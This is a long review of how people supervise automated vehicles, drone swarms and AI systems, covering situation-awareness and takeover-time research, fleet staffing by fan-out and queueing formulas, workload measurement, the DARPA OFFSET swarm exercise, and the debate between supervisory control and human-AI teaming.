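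Researchers disagree about how well measures of situation awareness predict performance. Endsley counted a measure as predictive in a given paper if at least one of its correlations with performance was statistically significant or nearly so, and averaged only those correlations. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed how easily a measure can meet this criterion. A typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, each would have a 41% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one of three independent correlations did so would be 79%. This chance rises with the number of correlations, so nearly any paper that reports enough of them will meet the criterion.

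Bakdash and colleagues then averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, including those Endsley had left out. The mean fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which means awareness scores would account for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%. Endsley had left some correlations out because not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but researchers have to decide which aspects are relevant before they see the results.

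The sensitivity figures have similar weaknesses. They too rely on finding at least one significant difference, and a study that analyses ten independent questions separately has about a 40% chance of finding one by luck. A measure that correctly shows no difference also counts as a failure if the researchers expected one. I would be surprised if these weaknesses explained all of SAGAT's advantage over SPAM, but 94% is probably too high.

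Later work suggests that situation awareness is modestly related to performance. A larger meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, led by Bakdash (2021), found a mean correlation of 0.26 between the two, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. Awareness can still be important when the correlation is weak, since a driver can understand a hazard perfectly but lack the time or skill to avoid it. However, an increase in SAGAT scores with a new display is not enough to show that the display improves safety.

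The evidence against self-ratings is more consistent. In a 2020 review that Moens and colleagues summarise, Endsley compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM. A few studies found that SART correlated moderately with these measures, but most found no significant correlation. In one study, which used a test that scores accuracy and confidence separately, SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success, even if they succeeded by luck. Similarly, in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had fixed a defect.

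SART can still be useful as a measure of confidence, because an operator who has lost track but feels confident has no reason to look again. To measure awareness itself, Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT wherever a simulation can be paused. They acknowledge that the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, though these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

### Takeover time in automated cars

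Research on automated driving measures readiness more directly. A car at level 3 of the six-level scale from the engineering body SAE International drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over on request. In a typical experiment, the participant reads or plays a game in a simulator while the car drives. Then two crashed vehicles block the lane and an alarm sounds. The takeover time runs from the alarm to the driver's first intervention, which many researchers define as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the obstacle or some other limit.

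*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table lists the differences that Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same study.

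| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

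The results for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, classifies the driver's other activities by their visual, auditory, physical and mental demands, which makes it easier to compare watching a film on a fixed screen with playing a game on a phone.

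The 2.72-second average is a poor guide to how long a car should give its driver to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and practice makes them faster, whereas a real driver may go months before the first request. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. Crashes come from the slowest responses, which a mean can hide. If one driver in 1,000 is asleep and takes a minute to respond, the mean rises only from 2.72 to 2.78 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

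It is also unclear how well the times apply on real roads, since only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator because they are in no danger. This fits a 2023 study by Wintersberger and colleagues, cited by Moens and colleagues, in which drivers reacted faster in naturalistic conditions than in simulations.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

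Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, checking their mirrors and adjusting their position before they touch the controls. Very short takeover times tend to occur in emergencies, so they can be a sign of danger. Several experiments found that drivers with a short time budget or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too hard.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) asks its driver to take over when a stationary obstacle is 200 metres, or 8 seconds, ahead. To stop from speed v within distance d, the car needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2d). A driver who brakes after 1.8 seconds has 155 metres left and needs 2.0 m/s², which is gentle. A driver who waits 4.5 seconds needs 3.6 m/s², which is firm but manageable, and one who waits 6 seconds needs 6.3 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

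The second driver therefore has nearly three more seconds to look around but must brake somewhat harder. If the first driver swerves early into the next lane without checking it, they may hit a car that the second driver would have seen. A ranking by takeover time would still put the first driver ahead. It makes more sense to assess whether the driver acted early enough to keep a safe margin, and to judge the manoeuvre separately.

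One measure of takeover quality is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing it, so a car 30 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds. The minimum is the lowest value reached during the manoeuvre. Other measures are the strongest braking and sideways acceleration, how far the car strays from its lane, and whether the driver checked the next lane before entering it. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set, so takeover quality is harder to compare across studies than takeover time. Longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers, a finding Liang (2025) also draws from the earlier meta-analysis. Carmakers can therefore gain more from earlier detection of trouble by sensors than from a more startling alarm.

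### When nobody is following the situation

A remote operator who answers a call from a driverless car may never have seen the street before, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone is already in the car and probably remembers what road they are on. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out that Endsley's account treats awareness as an ongoing process in which a person accumulates knowledge over a mission. Remote operators instead "drop in" on a scene and have to build their awareness from scratch.

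This undermines the usual way of sampling awareness, which is to freeze the task at random moments and question the operator. If an operator answers six calls an hour, each lasting a minute, a random freeze will fall within a call only one time in ten, and a session with three freezes has a 73% chance of missing every call. Between calls, the operator could answer almost no questions about a particular car's surroundings, and shouldn't need to. Twelve questions about each of 20 cars would make 240 facts, most out of date within seconds. An operator who tried to keep up with them would have little attention left for the car that needs it.

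Extra workload may also reduce people's situation awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased in an inspection task with uncrewed vehicles.

Ordinary performance measures also have gaps. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, note that a drone operator may do nothing for long periods while the aircraft is in transit or circling, which leaves no reaction times or errors to record. Many experiments avoid this problem by giving participants six or seven tasks a minute, but the results then apply to a much busier job than the real one.

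Between calls, an operator needs to know which vehicles need attention or soon will. A tester can freeze the fleet display and ask which vehicles are waiting for help, which is the most urgent, and which is likely to call next. The tester can score the answers with the same hit and false-alarm rates used for a monitor. If three of 20 vehicles need attention and the operator names four, two of them correctly, the hit rate is 67% and the false-alarm rate is 12%. The order of priority should be scored separately, because overlooking a car stopped on a railway crossing is much worse than overlooking one in a car park.

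A simulator at the US Naval Research Laboratory already combines two ways of asking such questions. In one, the simulation pauses, the screen disappears, and operators have to say where their drones and objectives are and where they are heading. In the other, they receive chat questions about the current situation or what will happen next. Chat questions are probably more practical in real operations, since operators have to answer messages anyway.

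Operators also need to be aware of the machine's plans and limits. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a trial in which an automated car classified a cloud of exhaust smoke as a solid object and stopped. An operator who sees only an empty road will not understand why the car has stopped, and one who sees only the car's warning may send it on a pointless detour. A human driver might edge forward through a crowd blocking the street, but not if the people were gathered around someone who was hurt. The car may be unable to tell the difference, and the operator has to know that it cannot make this kind of judgement.

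Some researchers treat situation awareness as a property of the whole system of people, displays and machines. On this view, an operator can keep less in mind if the car's software maintains a good record and presents it well. The idea suits remote operation, but Moens and colleagues found few tools that measure the awareness of a whole system.

### Rebuilding the picture after a call

For a person who steps in on request, the main measures are how long they take to build an adequate picture of the situation and how accurate that picture is. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials by Scholtz and colleagues with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Remote operators took about 29 seconds to gain awareness when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds on average when it requested help and could not give a cause.

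These times are far longer than the 2.72 seconds for drivers, but the two measures are not directly comparable. A takeover time ends when the driver first touches the controls, which can happen well before they understand the situation. The vehicles in the field trials were also very different from today's robotaxis. The gap between 29 and 162 seconds is more informative because it suggests that a good explanation from the vehicle can save an operator minutes.

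Laboratory work shows that people take longer to grasp some aspects of a traffic scene than others. In one experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, people watched traffic videos of different lengths and then reconstructed the scene. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds to place the other cars correctly, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. An operator may therefore feel well informed after ten seconds because they know where everything is, but not yet know what is about to move into the car's path.

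A tester could adapt this method to remote operation by connecting operators to unfamiliar scenes, cutting the video after 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds, and asking questions. Suppose operators answer 60% of the essential questions correctly after 10 seconds, 85% after 20 and 95% after 40. An employer who requires 95% would have to allow 40 seconds before the first instruction, and the car would have to be able to wait safely that long. In a second version, operators say when they are ready and the screens go blank at that moment, which shows whether they can tell when they know enough.

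The same tests can compare displays. Some systems offer a recording of the minutes before the call, which may supply part of the history that a driver would have had. More camera views may also help, but each takes time to absorb, and they can mislead. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He thought the camera faced forward when it pointed 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

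Remote drivers also lack some of the sensations they would have inside the car. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend asking them about things they would normally feel, such as the slope of the road and the speed of the car. They consider such questions suitable for closed test tracks, but on public roads they prefer eye tracking and observer ratings, which do not interrupt the driver. However, eye tracking mainly shows what a person has looked at, and someone can look straight at a pedestrian without realising that she is about to cross.

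### Questions for an operator connected to a stopped car

Knowing what people notice without prompting helps when writing fixed questions. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten people eight driving videos from motorways, rural roads, residential streets and main roads. When each video stopped, participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The sample was small and nobody had to act on what they saw, but the descriptions suggest topics a test might cover.

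The following set is an illustration. A driverless car has stopped in its lane behind a stationary van, and a remote operator has just connected. After a fixed time, the tester blanks the screens and asks:

| Question | What it tests | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is directly in front of the car, and how far away is it? | Perception | Sensor record |
| Who or what could the car hit if it moved now, including from behind or the side? | Perception | Sensor record, checked by an expert |
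| Which way was the camera you last used facing? | Perception | Display record |
| Is the road level, and is the car completely still? | Perception without bodily cues | Vehicle record |
| Is the van parked, broken down or waiting in traffic? | Comprehension | Scenario script |
| Is the car blocking anyone, such as an ambulance? | Comprehension | Scenario script |
| Why did the car stop? | The machine's limits | Software record, checked by an expert |
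| Has the car missed or misidentified anything? | The machine's limits | Comparison of its object list with the scene |
| What will the car do if you send no instruction? | The machine's plan | Software record |
| If you approve its proposed path, whose way will it cross? | Projection | Simulated continuation |
| What is likely to change in the next 30 seconds? | Projection | Simulated continuation |
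| What do you still need to find out before it can move? | Knowledge of one's own gaps | Expert judgement |

A simple percentage would be misleading, because an operator who gets eleven answers right but overlooks a child beside the car has failed. The tester should therefore score the safety-critical questions separately and record how confident the operator is in each answer. After the questions, the screens come back on and the operator decides what the car should do, so the tester can compare the operator's awareness with the quality of the decision. In some scenarios, the right decision should be to leave the car where it is. In others, the car should display the wrong reason for stopping, so that operators don't learn to repeat whatever is on the screen.

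## How many systems one person can look after

While a remote operator spends 40 seconds working out why one car has stopped, they cannot help another. The number of machines one person can look after therefore depends on how often each needs attention and how long the person takes to deal with it each time. A simple formula combines the two, but it overestimates the number because it leaves out the time machines spend waiting for help.

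### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of systems one person can handle before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich derived it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. NT is how long a robot performs acceptably without human attention, and IT is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to acceptable performance.

Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT. It therefore takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. The number of robots that would fill all of that time is the inverse:

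FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a survey drone flies by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 10, with nine drones flying while the operator deals with the tenth. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the fan-out to 19. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds has the same effect, so a quicker interface can raise the fan-out as much as a more capable drone.

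Both times can vary for the same robot. Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance, how difficult the surroundings are, and who the operator is, because someone who distrusts a robot will interrupt it sooner. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this doesn't help if the goal is to arrive quickly.

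Interaction time is hard to observe because much of it is thinking. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines it to include working out the robot's situation, deciding what to do and entering the instruction. A log of mouse clicks records little more than the entering of the instruction.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring fan-out directly. They can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, though this takes many trials. Or they can give an operator more robots than anyone could use and measure the average number working acceptably at a time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the equation in reverse, calculating the interaction effort from measurements of fan-out and how long the robots stayed active. But performance may also level off because the task has run out of work. If there are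 only two targets to visit, a third robot won't improve performance, no matter how good the interface is.

Designers still use fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, describes it as a way to estimate the largest fleet one person can control.

### Adding the waiting time

The formula describes a perfect shift, in which each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, and the operator notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

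FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Suppose the survey drone typically waits 30 seconds in the queue and another minute before anyone notices it. The fan-out is then 9/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 4.6, less than half the original figure.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. They each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Each person used one of four versions of the software, which either showed the schedule as a table, showed it as a timeline, recommended ways to avoid busy periods, or armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

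Most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed, which accounted for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution. In the busier session, including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% for the version of the software that fired automatically and by up to 67% for the other versions. People who received recommendations became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

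These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell also present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Another weakness of the formula is that waiting times depend on fleet size. The waits came from people with four aircraft, and queues would be longer with eight, so a designer cannot measure the waits once and use them for any number of vehicles.

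One way to reduce unnoticed waits is to have a separate person watch for them. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for abnormalities, from a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. It cites an argument that nobody can do both at once, because working out one vehicle's situation takes too much attention.

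### When requests arrive at random

Average times are misleading even if operators notice every request immediately. If ten drones each need one minute of help in every ten, and their requests arrive one after another, the operator is always busy and no drone waits. In practice, two requests will sometimes arrive together, and at other times none will. The operator cannot use a quiet minute to handle later requests in advance, so waits build up even though, on average, the work should fit into the time available.

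Call centres have the same problem and estimate their staffing needs with the Erlang C formula. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators of driverless cars. Let N be the number of staff on duty and A the average number who would be busy if nobody ever had to wait. The probability that a request has to wait is

P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

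If a request takes an average time T to handle, the average wait is P × T/(N − A). The formula assumes that vehicles call independently, that whoever is free takes the next request, and that many handling times are short and a few are long. It only works if N is greater than A.

In this invented example, a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each of which needs help once every two hours on average. Each request takes 90 seconds to handle. That makes 500 requests an hour, or 45,000 seconds of work, which would keep 12.5 people busy. The fan-out formula gives the equivalent ratio of 80 vehicles per person, because each two-hour cycle includes 90 seconds of interaction.

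| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96% | 85% | 152 s | 72% |
| 14 | 89% | 59% | 35 s | 36% |
| 15 | 83% | 40% | 14 s | 17% |
| 18 | 69% | 10% | 2 s | 2% |

Thirteen people can do all the work, but the average vehicle waits two and a half minutes, and about one in six waits more than five. With five more people, the average wait almost disappears. A company that wants short waits has to plan for about 56 vehicles per person instead of 80, which leaves its staff with nothing to do for almost a third of the time.

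The averages in the table cover all requests, including those that someone answers immediately. With 18 staff, the few vehicles that have to queue wait an average of 16 seconds. This may be fine for a car at the kerb but too long for one that has stopped on a tram line, so a real system would also need to answer urgent requests first.

How staff share the work is as important as how many there are. If each of the 18 operators had a fixed group of vehicles instead of taking the next request from anywhere in the fleet, the average wait would rise from 2 seconds to over 3 minutes, because vehicles would queue for a busy operator while others sat idle. Operators with fixed groups do get to know their vehicles and the local streets, but in this example that advantage would have to be very large to justify the delay. It is therefore difficult to say how many vehicles one person can look after without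 knowing how many colleagues that person has.

The results also depend heavily on handling time. Operators in the field trials described earlier needed 162 seconds just to understand an unexplained call for help. If requests took that long on average, the work would occupy 22.5 people, and 18 could never keep up.

### When every vehicle calls at once

The Erlang C formula is least reliable in an emergency, because a power cut or a flood affects many vehicles at once and their requests are no longer independent.

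Suppose requests in the example rise fivefold, so that each moving vehicle requests help every 24 minutes. The work would occupy 62.5 people. About 2,500 requests an hour would come in at first, but 18 staff can finish only 720. If vehicles stop while they wait, about 240 will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait about 20 minutes for an answer. Stopped vehicles make no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, with around 700 of the 1,000 vehicles waiting. To bring the chance of a wait back to about 10%, the company would need 74 people on duty.

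A surge of this kind occurred in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published by the robotaxi company Waymo, explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

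Stalled cars can also block each other, as some robotaxis did during the same outage, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Operators may then have to free the cars in a particular order, and answering requests as they arrive could waste time on a car that is still blocked.

No company could afford to keep enough staff for the worst case. Goodall estimated that about 19,000 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours (a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 test data). But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road at any moment in the Boston area alone. If they all needed a remote driver at once, all 19,000 operators together could serve only about one in eight.

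Reducing the number of requests is more practical. During the outage, Waymo paused its service and told cars to pull over. Afterwards, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. Either measure applies one decision to many cars, which is much faster than answering the same question hundreds of times, but a wrong decision would also apply to all of them.

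### Measuring workload

People make more mistakes when they have too much to do, and they can also perform badly when they have too little. Queueing formulas don't account for this. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the staffing example, a staff of 18 would be busy just under 70% of the time, and a staff of 13 far more. But the share of time someone is busy is a crude measure of workload, because a minute spent confirming a route is easier than a minute spent working out whether a car has hit someone.

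The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also see these six items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The final score is an average of the ratings, weighted by how often the person chose each item in the 15 comparisons.

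The questionnaire is cheap and does not interrupt the work, but it depends on operators' memory and how they interpret the questions. Donmez, Pina and Cummings note in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* that some people report their peak workload and others their average. This is a serious problem when measuring the workload of people who operate highly autonomous systems, because someone who has had two quiet hours and four frantic minutes could reasonably give a very low score or a very high one.

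Researchers can also measure how much capacity a person has left by adding a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic or sorting objects. If operators solve more sums with a new display while controlling the robots equally well, the display has probably reduced their workload. But the extra task adds work, and people may neglect the robots to do it. In real operations, researchers can instead measure how long operators take to reply to routine messages, which adds no work.

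Performance on the main task is a poor substitute for these measures. Donmez and colleagues explain that people with spare capacity compensate when a job gets harder, so their results stay the same until they are close to their limit. A manager who looks only at results may conclude that an operator can take on ten more vehicles when even one more would be too many.

Physical signals such as heart rate, breathing and sweating provide a continuous record, including during the frantic four minutes, but they respond to more than workload. For example, skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats, which may be because they are working hard or because they are nervous.

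Too little work can be as much of a problem as too much. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, unnoticed problems accumulated, by definition, while operators were not doing anything else. There is some evidence that people prefer a busier job, too. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated cars past road works, participants were more satisfied when they handled two requests in parallel than when they had only one. (Satisfaction is not the same as safety, of course.)

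Employers therefore have to balance keeping waits short, which takes spare staff, against keeping those staff busy. If requests in the invented fleet fell to a fifth of their usual rate at night, 18 people would be busy only 14% of the time. Sending some of them home would keep the rest busier but leave fewer people to handle a sudden surge. It may be better to give them other useful work that they can drop immediately.

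### One commander and a hundred robots

OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the most ambitious test of these limits outside a laboratory. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders at the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 at a Fort Campbell site where the army practises fighting in towns. Small ground vehicles and drones had to gather information and find and secure a high-value target, while avoiding or disabling simulated enemies and explosives.

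A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset saw the robots on a three-dimensional model of the site. The commander chose from a menu of preset plays, such as inspecting the outside of a building, instead of steering the robots. Software then picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Drones flew back on their own for battery changes. The commander could also start whole phases of a plan that the team had prepared before the mission. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the job to that of a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

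Preset plays avoid the limit in the fan-out formula, which assumes that an operator deals with vehicles one at a time. If ordering a play takes 30 seconds, the interaction time per drone is 30 seconds with one drone but only 1.5 seconds with 20. The limit returns when vehicles need individual attention. Both commanders said that selecting particular vehicles by hand increased their workload, and one reported feeling "red lined" when doing it continually. The commanders sometimes had to do this because the software mixed real and simulated drones in the same play, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people near the launch area.

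To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues divided it into five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates for each component except the visual one, and an algorithm combined them into an overall score every five seconds. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload and scores of 25 or less as underload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

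Over 12 shifts, the average score was 47. About 3% of the 12,181 usable scores were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range. Commanders often crossed the overload threshold but usually returned below it quickly. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions.

The timing of the overloads suggests that equipment reliability can matter more for staffing than the number of robots. On a day when distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander tried to launch every available vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. In those first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores were in the overload range, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. But the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles.

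The study shows that a highly trained person can command a large swarm under difficult conditions, but not that an ordinary operator could. There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system and had been with the project for four years. They also had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for safety problems, maintained the software that assigned the robots, and passed on instructions.

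The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. During the main period of data collection, the team had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles and added simulated ones. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and reached a total of 103 vehicles only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The largest physical fleet, with 140 vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders working together.

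Identifying people and objects was easier for the robots than it would be in a real mission, because printed tags stood in for people, bombs and clues. A robot that read a tag could look up what it meant, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less certain identifications might increase the commander's workload.

The workload scores also have large gaps. The headset could not track eye movements, so the visual component was a fixed average from a model of a different task, although a commander in virtual reality relies heavily on vision. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress apparently inflated the physical component, which exceeded 60 at the start of the visitors' day, when the commander was making little physical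 effort but reported being very stressed. The scores are more useful for seeing when workload rose and fell than for deciding whether it was acceptable.

Finally, there was no controlled comparison with a smaller swarm or with two commanders on the same mission. Completing a mission shows that the arrangement can work, but not how many robots went unused, how many problems the commander missed, or whether adding a second commander would have improved the result. Civil operators each look after far fewer systems, partly because US rules, as *GURU* (2026) summarises them, require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time.

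### More recent multi-drone studies

Real fleets change size as drones break down, run out of power or join a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such changes. Across two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of swarms of 4 to 24 moving drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

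When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, accuracy barely changed. Participants tended to report the same or lower workload after a small increase, and the same or higher workload after a small decrease, compared with when the swarm had been that size all along. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as effort carrying over after the harder task ends. The effect on workload disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones, but sudden large increases made people less accurate.

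The workload pattern could also have a simpler cause. People who have just given a high rating may give another fairly high one out of habit, which would look like leftover effort. The task was also very different from commanding drones. Participants only watched short clips, and Hunt and colleagues accept that software could do most of this monitoring. The drop in accuracy after large increases is more relevant to staffing. When an operator goes on a break, a company should probably not transfer 12 vehicles to a colleague all at once.

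Other work aims to help the operator instead of changing the fleet. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested software that suggests what an operator should do next. Participants believed they could manage an average of 7.5 drones with it and 6.8 without it. These figures measure confidence, which is often a poor guide to performance. The advice also gave participants additional tasks, and reading it may have used some of the attention it saved.

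Language models could reduce interaction time further by turning one spoken or written instruction into a plan for several drones. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) tried this in 255 simulated missions. It also separately compared teams of one to five drones and derived a simple rule for predicting how long a mission will take, which an operator could use to decide how many drones to send. But no people took part in the study, so it did not measure how long operators would need to write an instruction, check the plan and notice a mistake.

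## Supervisor, teammate or interdependent partner

An operator who gives a group of drones one instruction and checks the resulting plan acts much like a supervisor. If the software also questions the instruction, proposes another plan and asks for help when it gets stuck, some researchers would call the two a team. Others think "teammate" is a misleading name for a machine. A third group focuses less on the label than on the points in a task where person and machine need each other. The choice affects how an employer would measure the operator's performance. The employer would judge a supervisor mainly on noticing and correcting faults, but would also judge a team member on giving the machine the information it needs.

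### The case for keeping the supervisor

Sheridan restated the supervisory model in a 2021 handbook chapter. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes its strict definition, in which the person and the computer communicate intermittently. The definition sets no minimum frequency, so someone who receives information from a machine twice a day can still be its supervisor.

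The five functions also remain necessary however capable the machine is. Even an excellent human colleague needs to know the goal, and someone has to check the results, deal with any problems and improve the next plan. Managers do this without watching their staff all day. Their staff also ask questions, raise objections and warn of delays, so two-way communication is compatible with supervision.

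Responsibility is another reason to keep the model. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, argued at a 2026 aviation conference that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe flight (Aerospace America, 2026). "Supervisor" describes this unequal relationship better than "teammate."

Sheridan attributed failures such as Patriot's attacks on friendly forces partly to a poor understanding of human limits in supervisory control. He noted that the army had found unclear procedures and missing training standards. On this view, the army needed to improve supervisory control rather than adopt a different model.

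Under this defence, however, the model gives designers little guidance, because it fits almost every system if monitoring can mean anything from watching a screen to reading a weekly report. The model works better as a list of duties than as a description of one person's job.

### What teaming adds

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which concentrates on military uses, makes the fullest case for treating AI systems as team members. It describes a team as two or more members who share a goal, have assigned roles and depend on each other's work. A soldier's rifle, helmet and map are tools by this standard, however much the soldier relies on them. People who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

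The report argues that more capable machines need more coordination. A drone that only holds its altitude requires little communication, but if it can decide to leave a search area and recharge, the people on the ground need to know when it does, because they may be counting on it to cover that area. Members of a good team also back each other up and adapt when the situation changes, and giving each member separate orders does not ensure that they will.

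Researchers at NASA have proposed three requirements for such a team: the person and machine exchange information about the goals and the reasons for them, the machine shows what it is doing and why, and the operator can reassign tasks during the work. Pritchett similarly wants automation to announce its actions, explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp, and ask for help as it nears its limits. Her example is a pilot who tells a colleague in advance that they will slow down if they hit turbulence. Most automation cannot recognise its limits, she says, which leaves the supervisor waiting for something to happen.

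Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI assistants, process too much information too quickly for a person to check. The models may not detect when a task exceeds their capabilities, and their behaviour varies enough that an operator may not know what counts as abnormal. A display showing everything relevant about their state would overwhelm the operator. People who feel they have little control over the outcome may also feel less responsible for it.

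In their view, supervision offers only "negative control", correcting a system after something has gone wrong. They prefer "positive control", in which the person contributes throughout the task. This would also let the person make better use of what the system can do.

These arguments show that supervising such models is hard, but they don't show that teaming with them is easier. Team members need a shared understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits, and Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet. An operator who can't predict a model well enough to supervise it will also struggle to coordinate with it.

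Part of their argument is also out of date. In 2024, they pointed out that foundation models needed regular prompting and someone to verify each output, which hardly resembled occasional supervision. This still fairly describes a conversation with a chatbot, but an agent that works for a day on one instruction and then submits a report is closer to Sheridan's definition. Their point about speed, however, is stronger now than when they made it.

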